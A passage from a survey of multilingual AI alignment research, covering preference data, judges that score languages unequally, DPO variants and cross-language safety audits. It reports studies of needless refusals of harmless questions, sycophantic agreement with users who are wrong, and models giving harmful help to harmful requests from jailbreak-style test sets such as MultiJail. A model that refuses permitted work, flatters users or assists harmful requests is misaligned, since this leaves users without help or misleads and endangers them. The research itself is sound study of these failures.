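### An experiment to separate the causes

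No published experiment has varied the annotators, the language of the text and the use of translation independently. To do so, researchers could collect preferences in, say, English, Turkish, Spanish and Korean. Each set would have the same number of comparisons and the same mix of subjects. Annotators would write the prompts themselves, pass equally strict screening and follow guidelines in their own language. Professional translators would then put each set into the other three languages without changing the labels, giving 16 training sets. Each possible cause predicts a different result:

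| Why English might lead | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better annotators | The English annotators' judgements work best in all four languages |
| The language of the text | The English versions work best, whoever made the judgements |
| Translation damage | Each set works best in the language in which people wrote it |
| More data | English has no lead, because every set is the same size |

If the English versions won, researchers could repeat the experiment on a base model pretrained on equal amounts of text in each language. The advantage should then shrink if it came from pretraining rather than the model's design. The tests would need native speakers to judge answers to questions written in their own language, including questions on subjects such as tenancy law, where the right answer depends on the country.

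Researchers could run a cheaper version with existing data. *mR3* (2025) describes a public collection of about 140,000 votes from the website LMArena, of which 52% are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese, enough for about 7,000 votes in each of the four languages. Taking equal samples and translating them in both directions would test the effects of data quantity, translation and the language of the text. This would not fully test the effect of annotators, because visitors to the site choose their own questions, and nobody has checked whether Polish and English visitors vote with equal care.

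## Tests of automated judges and English reference answers in other languages

Much of the evidence that English preferences work in other languages comes from LLM judges, language models prompted to rate or compare answers in place of a person. Wu and colleagues' ranking of source languages changed with the judge they used. Developers also train models on automated ratings, so a judge that treats languages differently can distort both a model's training and the test that should reveal the problem.

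### Choosing the better of two answers

RewardBench, the English test that Hong and colleagues used in translation, has 2,985 questions, each with a better and a worse answer to choose between. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated it into 22 other languages with Google Translate and had people check the translations. They removed questions that depend on English, such as a request for rhymes with "moon". About 2,870 questions per language remained, covering ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).

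Every model did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points for LLM judges and by more than 8 for reward models. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, varied little across languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. One reward model, Tülu 2.5, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but only 56.3% in Hindi, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 2 points in reasoning and about 6 in each of the other categories. Reasoning answers may be easier to compare after translation because a wrong sum is still wrong in another language. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points, so some of the gap with English may come from the translations rather than the judges.

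The researchers also asked annotators who were native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which answers they preferred. At first, the annotators agreed with the English labels 80–87% of the time. After the researchers refined the data and discussed disagreements with them, agreement rose to 94–98%. In most of the disputed cases, the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal, and the researchers treated this preference as a mistake. Some of these probably were mistakes, but the final figures partly measure how well annotators applied the English test's standard once someone had explained it.

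Newer models rank translated answers more accurately. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, report average accuracies of 88.2% for a recent reward model and 90.8% for a recent LLM judge, both from the Qwen family.

### Giving a whole language higher marks

A judge can rank answers perfectly within each language and still treat languages unequally. Suppose it marks a good and a bad answer to each of three questions, in English and in Hindi, and adds two points to everything in Hindi:

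| Question | English, good | English, bad | Hindi, good | Hindi, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The good answer always gets the higher mark, so ranking accuracy is 100% in both languages. But a safety filter that passes anything with a mark of 4 or more would block all three bad English answers and let through two of the three bad Hindi ones. Ranking tests can't detect this because both Hindi answers in a comparison get the same extra two points.

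A judge can also rank answers wrongly without shifting its marks overall. If it gave each pair of Hindi answers the same two marks as the English pair but swapped them, the average mark and pass rate would be the same in both languages, but every Hindi comparison would be wrong. Ranking errors matter most when a developer uses the judge to choose between answers in one language, as in best-of-n sampling, while shifts in marks matter most for filters with a fixed pass mark.

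Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared the scores that four LLM judges and four reward models gave to RewardBench answers in English and the 22 languages of M-RewardBench. On a scale of 1 to 5, the LLM judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.41 in Turkish, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. The rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81 for the reward models and weaker for the LLM judges.

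The researchers then set a single pass mark for all languages at the median score. On the harder chat questions, the reward models' pass rates differed by 43 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages. On safety questions, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that accepted this premise failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

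Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on safety and harder chat questions. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages in all four tests.

One of Zhou and colleagues' reward models ranked 97% of ordinary chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew. An ordinary ranking test would have revealed that gap, so their description of ranking accuracy as uniformly high overstates how well the problem was hidden.

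### Why the scores might be higher

One might expect a judge to give lower marks in languages it handles badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model that is unsure what good text looks like in a language has lower expectations and so marks more generously. To test this for the reward models, they measured how surprising each answer was to the underlying language model:

surprise = −(sum of log P(token | the question and the earlier tokens))

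Languages with more surprising answers got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81 when the researchers pooled the reward models. But the measure depends heavily on the tokeniser. For one model based on Llama 3.1, total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, while the average per token was nearly the same (33.97 and 33.52), so almost all of the difference came from Hebrew having more tokens. The researchers argue that the total is the right measure because dividing by the number of tokens hides how hard the language is for the model. However, both averages look too high. A model guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average only about 11.8, so there may be an error in the calculation.

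Other measures support the idea better. The researchers had two of the LLM judges assess each answer five times and measured how much the five assessments differed in meaning. The judges were less consistent in the languages they marked higher, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

Uncertainty doesn't explain everything, though. Within a single language, three of the four reward models gave *lower* scores on average to the more surprising chat answers. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and question type, an answer's language also helped to predict its score after the researchers accounted for surprise.

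A simpler explanation may be that the judges are less accurate in some languages, rather than more generous. The researchers compared scores for only the worse answer from each pair, because good answers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. If a judge is less accurate in Hindi than in English, it will detect fewer of the flaws in a bad Hindi answer and score it higher. It might also detect fewer of the strengths in a good Hindi answer and score it lower. Consistent with this, the reward models' scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Comparing average scores for the good answers would help to settle the question.

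Translation may have had a similar effect. Gureja and colleagues produced the translations with Google Translate and human checks, though Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work. A clumsy translation could hide what was wrong with an answer, and only the English answers were untranslated. The LLM judges also received their instructions in the language of the answer, which may have affected their marks, but this can't explain the pattern in the reward models, which received no instructions.

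Whatever the cause, when all languages share one pass mark, a bad answer is more likely to pass in some languages than in others. The researchers tried subtracting from each score the difference between its language's average and the overall average. This cut the average gap in pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since each language had only 100 answers per category. The correction also requires software to identify the language, which is unreliable for text that mixes languages.

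### Training on English reference answers

Developers can also use English as the standard in training, by deciding which answers in another language are better with the help of English answers or labels. Four recent methods rely on English to different degrees:

| Source | What decides which answer is better | Training languages besides English | Main checks on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CM-Align* | Similarity to the model's most typical English answer | Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish | Correct answers, for mathematics |
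| *Language Chain in Alignment* | Labels from an English dataset | Bengali, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili | An OpenAI model, gpt-5-chat |
| *CAPO* | Human corrections of machine translations | Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and automatic rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reward model trained on English preferences | Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Tests with fixed answers and two LLM judges |

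All four train the language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it calculates a score for each answer from the language model's own probabilities:

s(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

As in reinforcement learning, π is the model's current probability and π₀ is its probability before this training. DPO then trains on these scores with the same loss that developers use to train reward models.

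In *CM-Align*, the model first writes 30 answers to each question in every language. The English answer that agrees best with the other English answers becomes the reference. This is an answer with the most common final number for mathematics, the program most similar to the others for code, and the answer whose vector is most similar to the others' for open questions. In each other language, the answer closest to the English reference becomes the chosen answer and the furthest becomes the rejected one.

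The method raised a small Llama 3.2 model's average accuracy on mathematics problems in ten languages from 58.8% to 65.8%, compared with 62.6% for fine-tuning on translated English solutions. Accuracy also improved in some languages that were not in the training data. It rose from 49.2% to 58.8% in Japanese, but by only 0.4 points in Thai, or one problem in 250. These results come from a version of the method that also used the known correct answers, so they don't show how well agreement among English answers works by itself.

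English answers are a reasonable reference for mathematics. The model solved 71.6% of the problems in English before training, more than in any other language, and the correct answer doesn't change in translation. Much the same is true of code, since a program has to do the same thing whatever language the request is in.

The method can go wrong on open questions. Suppose the model answers the Izmir tenant's rent question in English, and most of its answers describe the rules in American cities. The method would then choose the Turkish answer closest to those, and might reject one that correctly explained Turkish law. Even where the facts are the same everywhere, it would favour Turkish answers with the content and emphasis of a typical English one.

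*Language Chain in Alignment* makes the best case for using English on open questions. For each question in Swahili, for example, training uses four answers and teaches the model to rank them in this order:

1. The good answer in Swahili
2. The good answer in English
3. The poor answer in Swahili
4. The poor answer in English

The loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss over all six pairs of answers. The researchers gave the four answers values of 9, 7, 5 and 4, and pairs with a larger difference in value get more weight. Good and poor Swahili differ by 4, so that pair gets more weight than good Swahili and good English, which differ by 2. The weights also depend on how the model currently ranks the answers.

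With Llama 3 8B, the judge preferred the trained model to the fine-tuned model it started from in 62% of Swahili comparisons and 56% of Bengali ones. Ordinary DPO on the same data made the model worse, scoring 47% and 37%. In Chinese, the two methods scored almost the same, 62% and 60%. A model that knows little Swahili may therefore learn more about what makes a good answer when it can compare Swahili answers with English ones. But it seems to need some ability in the language first, because both methods scored below 50% in Swahili and Bengali with the older Llama 2.

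These figures are less certain because the same model, gpt-5-chat, translated the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own translations. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, which needs no judge, the new method beat ordinary DPO with Llama 3 by 4.3 points in Indonesian, 1.0 in Swahili and 0.3 in Korean.

The order of the four answers also reflects a judgement that users would prefer a good English answer to a poor Swahili one. When the researchers swapped those two, the win rate rose from 62% to 67% in Swahili and fell by about two or three points in each of the other four languages. A Swahili speaker who reads no English would presumably prefer the poor Swahili answer.

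### Relying less on English

*CAPO* used only 100 preference pairs for each of eight languages, taken from human corrections of machine-translated English sentences. The method adds a term to the DPO loss that is meant to make training depend more on clear preferences than on doubtful ones.

GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting model's conversations in seven languages at an average of 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 for ordinary DPO and 7.03 for the original Llama 3.1 model. The score rose from 6.55 to 7.62 in Chinese but fell from 7.43 to 7.07 in German. The judge may mark Chinese and German on different scales, so comparing two models within one language is safer than comparing one model's scores across languages. On a test that checks by rule whether a model followed instructions, strict accuracy rose from 23% with DPO to 29% in Japanese but changed by no more than 2 points in English, French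 and Spanish.

These gains are promising for such a small dataset, but the researchers' explanation for them is doubtful. They say the added term, the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities, grows as the model favours the chosen answer more, but because log-probabilities are negative, the ratio shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues use no English reference answers. Their model writes 64 answers to each question in each language, and a reward model scores them. Each training pair consists of a chosen answer, which has the highest score, and a rejected answer, whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average. The researchers use this rejected answer instead of the lowest-scoring one because earlier work in English had found that it gave better training pairs.

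The reward model is built on a multilingual language model but learned its preferences only from English. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough, because DPO depends only on the difference between two answers. A shift that raises or lowers all Danish scores equally therefore has no effect. However, the method still depends on the reward model ranking Danish answers correctly, and a preference for a certain tone learned from English would bias every Danish pair toward that tone.

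They trained two models, EuroLLM-9B and a smaller Aya model. On tests with fixed answers, the average score in each language changed by −1.3 to +3.6 points. By comparison, fine-tuning on translated answers lowered the Aya model's Italian score by about 11 points. Training a model on its own answers may be safer than training it on translated ones, because it isn't learning to produce unfamiliar text.

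The results for open questions depended on the judge. A Qwen model preferred the trained versions to the originals in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM and 56% to 66% for Aya. A Mistral model also preferred the trained EuroLLM in every language, but by a smaller margin than the Qwen judge in all except English. For Aya, it preferred the trained version in only four languages, rated the two about equal in Italian, and slightly preferred the original in Danish and English. The Qwen judge is more accurate on M-RewardBench (90.8% compared with 78.9%), which is a reason to trust it more. But the reward model was also built on a Qwen model, so the two may favor the same kinds of answers. Ratings by Danish and Italian speakers would be better evidence than ratings by a third LLM judge.

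### Preferences from native speakers

Indonesian has more than 200 million speakers, but Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *INDOPREF*, found no preference dataset that native speakers had written for it. They built one from 522 prompts that fluent speakers wrote in Indonesian, unlike MENLO's prompts, which began as English templates. Some of the prompts were adapted from local articles, essays and teaching materials. Five language models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers rated the answers for relevance and fluency and picked the best. This produced 4,099 preference pairs.

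The researchers used the pairs to test 12 judges and reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, matching the annotators' preferences 74.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 69.8% of the time. On M-RewardBench, the older GPT-4o had scored 82.0% in Indonesian. The answers in the new dataset may have been closer in quality, so the lower scores don't prove that judges fail on native material. But they do suggest that a judge's score on translated pairs is a poor guide to how often it will agree with Indonesian speakers about the answers models actually give.

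The judges' accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on 77% of creative writing pairs, 62% of safety pairs and 55% of translation pairs, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy fell to 63.5%, while Gemini's fell only to 73.9%. An LLM judge for Indonesian may therefore work better with English instructions, but developers can find this out only by comparing its choices with those of Indonesian speakers.

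Such data takes a lot of work to produce. Each group had to rate 2,610 answers to 522 prompts on two criteria and choose the best answer to each prompt. The ratings alone number at least 10,440 across the groups. Having a model translate English pairs, as in *Language Chain in Alignment*, takes much less work.

Using native speakers doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. Wiyono and colleagues had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds, and acknowledge that the annotators' preferences may not reflect those of the wider population. Agreement between the two groups was very high, with an alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, but this doesn't show whether other Indonesians would agree with them.

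The annotators were also limited to the answers the models had written. If all five models gave a tenant in Jakarta advice based on American law, the annotators could mark every answer down for relevance, but the dataset would still record one as preferred.

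## Audits of aligned models across languages

Several studies in 2023 and 2024 found that aligned models gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Researchers generally concluded that safety falls steadily as a language's resources fall.

Newer audits don't consistently find that models are safer in English. Some models now give the most harmful answers in English, and faulty test translations probably explain some of the largest gaps between languages. Researchers have also begun to measure other failures, such as refusing harmless questions or agreeing with a user who is wrong.

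### Separating the model from the test

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts, mostly harmful requests, with translations into nine other languages. They ran most models at four settings that control how varied the answers are, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each. GPT-5.2 rated the safety of all 1.9 million answers.

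The share of harmful answers ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one Grok configuration. A single rate can't show why a model fails, though. If a model does badly in Swahili, it may be weak in every language, Swahili may be hard for all models, or a few prompts may cause trouble only in Swahili. The researchers separated these possibilities with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together:

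P(safe answer) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ is the function that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability.

| Symbol | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General robustness | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely | Prompt |
| γ | How much difficulty the language adds to every prompt | Language |
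| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are 0 there. Suppose θ is 3, and β and α are both 1. In English, the difference is 2 and the model answers safely 88% of the time. If Swahili adds 0.3 to every prompt's difficulty and lowers this model's robustness by 0.2, the difference falls to 1.5 and the rate to 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the difference falls to 0 and the rate to 50%.

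To put the languages on one scale, the researchers picked 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and held τ close to 0 for them. They also assumed that τ was small for most other prompts unless there was evidence otherwise. The data can't fully separate γ from δ. If every model does worse in Swahili, the formula makes the same predictions whether Swahili is harder or all the models are weaker in it, so the split depends on the statistical assumptions.

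The evidence is stronger for the gaps specific to a prompt and language. When the researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, including τ improved the predictions. The chance of ranking a random safe result above a random harmful one rose from 0.887 to 0.939.

### Models that are least safe in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers at a higher rate in English than in any other language. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so the count by model is more informative, and six of the 16 models showed the pattern. For Grok, 22.0% of answers were harmful in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the older studies.

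A model can look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. The researchers checked Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages for such misunderstandings and found them in only about 2%. Correcting for them changed the rates by less than a percentage point. The judge might also have been more lenient in Bengali, but the same judge scored every model family, and only some showed the reversal. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from the affected configurations and confirmed that the models had given detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language.

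Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a collection that its makers had translated by machine. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Whether English is a model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the test.

Nobody has explained the reversal. Both sets of prompts were written in English, so they may be more effective in English. The researchers doubt this because it should have affected every model family. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since some models may be more sensitive than others to the original wording.

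The older pattern of models giving more harmful answers in other languages than in English hasn't disappeared. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested Meta's released Llama 3.1 models on harmful requests in 12 European languages. The 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests, compared with about 34% of the Slovenian and Latvian ones. The 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests in English, 7.4% in Slovenian and 5.6% in Latvian. A language model had generated the requests separately in each language, so they may not have been equally difficult, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the smaller model's.

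### Mistranslated test prompts

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues. They judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Translation quality had little effect on the overall results, explaining only about 1% of the variation in τ. But six of the 50 largest gaps in these languages involved a serious mistranslation, compared with about two expected by chance.

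One English prompt about how to hot-wire a car was mistranslated into Bengali as how to warm one up. The judge marked 57% of the answers to the Bengali prompt as harmful, although some models may only have explained how to warm up a car. In another Bengali prompt, "drugs" became "medicine". Translation errors like these tend to make other languages look less safe than they are, so they can't explain why some models do worst in English.

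The hot-wiring prompt also distorts a finding about subject matter. The researchers report that gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft and weapons, and smaller for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, τ averaged 4.02 for theft and 2.17 for discrimination. But the hot-wiring prompt produced seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The average for weapons, 2.70, does not depend on that prompt.

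Even a perfectly translated prompt can be a poor cultural fit. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations but very large gaps between languages, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One asked for an American politician's Social Security number, which may not sound like a serious breach of privacy to a Bengali speaker. A sample of 30 is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

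### Needless refusals and less helpful answers

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. MultiJail also gives credit for some needless refusals. One of its prompts asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly or wholly harmless.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured the downsides of safety training for people who ask harmless questions. They took 100 questions from each of three tests whose questions only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They had GPT-4o translate the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

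A model may answer badly in Thai just because its Thai is poor. To allow for this, the researchers compared each of four models with a copy that other developers had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. GPT-5-mini read both answers and chose the more helpful one. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the modified copy won.

This penalty was on average 19.3 points higher in the other languages than in English for Google's Gemma 3, and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. Because the judge might have favoured longer answers, the researchers also compared only pairs of similar length, which reduced the gaps to 13.3 and 8.0 points. Llama 3.3 showed smaller differences between languages.

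The word "cost" is a little misleading, because in a check on three of the models, the safety-trained versions were more helpful overall in every language. The judge preferred their answers 68% of the time in English, but only 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean. Modifying the copies may have damaged them in other ways, which would inflate these figures. The researchers tested the copies on ordinary tasks and found any damage to be similar across languages, so the comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the size of the cost in any one language.

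The fourth model, Qwen3, showed the opposite pattern, with a cost of 57.4% in English and an average of 47.9% in four other languages. The researchers attribute this to safety training that had less effect outside English, which left users of other languages with fewer needless restrictions but also less protection.

The researchers then trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from its base model, using the same 60,000 multilingual examples for both. One version also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The burden from safety training was again highest in English, at 57.9%, compared with an average of 41.6% in the other four languages. This is the paper's cleanest comparison, because neither version had gone through the modification. It supports the result for Qwen3 but not the paper's broader claim that speakers of other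 languages consistently bear a greater burden. The paper has no similar check for Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5, the two models with the strongest evidence for that claim. Safety training seems able to burden either English speakers or speakers of other languages, depending on how developers do it.

Needless refusals explain only part of the helpfulness lost to safety training, so a test that only counts refusals would miss the rest. On the hardest of the three tests, differences in refusals closely matched differences in lost helpfulness. On the other two, refusal rates were nearly the same with and without safety training, and most of the loss came from less useful answers. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more practical detail or covered more of the subject. For example, a Thai tenant who asks how to fight an eviction might get sensible general advice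 without the steps to take.

The judge's choices matched those of native speakers reasonably well in English, Korean and Chinese, with kappa between 0.63 and 0.66. When both picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Each language had only one annotator, so these figures don't measure how much speakers of the same language differ.

### Agreement with users' opinions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages and 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities.

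For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, instead of having the model write its own. They calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens in each reply, and counted the model as sycophantic on that prompt if the agreeing reply scored higher. The last column of the table covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

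| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages with almost no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The rates generally rise as resources fall, but Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 are exceptions. Sarvam-M's developers specialised it for Indian languages, which make up part of the low-resource group, and it did slightly better in that group than in high-resource languages. Its rate then nearly tripled in the last group. Developers can avoid the problem in low-resource languages by training for them.

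It is less certain that the problem is sycophancy. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. Shah and colleagues regard the probability method as a way to keep poor language skills out of the results, but a model still has to understand the two replies to prefer one for the right reason. Poor comprehension would also explain why the increase was about as large on harmless topics as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen 2.5). But several models chose agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which poor comprehension wouldn't explain. Those models may really be more agreeable in these languages, or the agreeing replies may have been easier to predict for some other reason.

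The researchers argue that tokenisers cause much of the increase in sycophancy, since it was higher in languages where a word takes more tokens. They defined a word as the text between two spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so they would have very high token counts per word with almost any tokeniser. These languages also have the least training data, and the study didn't vary the tokeniser while keeping the rest of a model the same.

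### The same models before and after alignment

Most audits test only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell what alignment changed. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared several training stages of four chat models, each with 7 billion parameters and built on Llama 2 or Mistral. These models are old and small, but few studies have followed the same models through training.

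The first test used English conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers playing a word-guessing game. The model read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the secret word. Before alignment, the models got about 5% to 8% right in each dialect. One round of supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1.

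Alignment improved the models' performance for all three groups, including Indian and Nigerian speakers. Before alignment, the models played the game too poorly for a difference between groups to show, so their nearly equal results at that stage mean little. Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training changed it much less.

In a second test, the models answered questions about short passages in nine languages. Tülu 2's developers had meant to train it on English, but Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of its fine-tuning data was in other languages. Much of this came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Tülu improved in all nine languages on multiple-choice questions, and in six of the nine when it had to find the answer in the passage. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, got worse at finding the answer in six of the nine.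 The multilingual data is a plausible reason for the difference. But the two models were built on different base models, and nobody retrained Tülu without the extra data to check.

The researchers then compared the models' opinions with national surveys, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans before alignment, but 3.5 points closer to those of Americans afterwards. Its answers were already closer to those of Americans than to those of Jordanians or Chinese people, and alignment widened the gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The other models moved in the same direction. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not clearly change.

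Three of the four chat models learned from preferences that GPT-4 supplied. American annotators could therefore have influenced these models only indirectly, through GPT-4 or the other training data.

A reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the language model it trains. The researchers used the reward model behind Starling, one of the four chat models, to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of about 20 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' favourability ratings of them in a 2017 poll. But Starling's own ranking stayed close to its base model's. The researchers suggest that questions like these rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model could not change the answers.

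### Refusal training in 12 languages

Little safety data exists outside English, so developers need to know how well safety training on English examples works in other languages. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, who used DPO to restore refusals in two modified Llama models. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across all 12 languages.

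| Preference data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages, including English | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Even English-only training removed most of the harmful answers, but the rest were unevenly spread across languages. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. The paper's results for the smaller model contradict its claim that the balanced mixture worked best for both models.

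After English-only training, the smaller model had a low rate, but it also often switched to English when replying. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand it. The larger model nearly always replied in the right language.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Averaging their results over the 12 test languages gives a harmful-answer rate of 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French, 5.8% after German and 20.8% after Latvian. English was therefore the best source language for refusals, at least for this model. But a Llama model wrote all the refusals, and it may write better ones in English than in Latvian.

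General knowledge scores fell by less than one point in every language, which is reassuring. But every preference pair in the training data taught the models to refuse, and neither the knowledge questions nor the paper's fluency tests would show whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Safety training with local examples

Needless refusals were a serious risk in a study of Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) built training prompts from posts on Singaporean forums, half of them safe and half unsafe, and used them to train SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for South-East Asian languages.

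The researchers compared DPO with another method, KTO. DPO needs pairs of answers, which they had only for the unsafe prompts. KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad, so they could also use it to train on good answers to safe prompts.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
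| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on all prompts | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in toxicity. DPO then reduced toxicity slightly further, but the model began to refuse nearly a quarter of safe prompts. KTO avoided this only when its training data included safe prompts, so including them seems to matter more than the choice of method. Developers who build refusal data for a new language would be wise to collect safe prompts in that language too.

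The paper's summary reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is a reduction of 83%. The model also refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, so at least 8.3% of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and toxic. The toxicity detector may have flagged refusals that repeated an offensive word.

Training on Singlish also reduced toxic answers in standard English, from 19.5% to 5.9% on a separate test about minority groups. Lim and colleagues didn't train a version on English safety data for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement in Singlish required Singlish examples.

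Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged and use a second model to screen what people type. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, built such a filter for Taiwanese Mandarin. They tested it on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that resemble them. One harmful prompt spreads a local rumour that eating shrimp with lemon is poisonous, and its harmless counterpart debunks the rumour.

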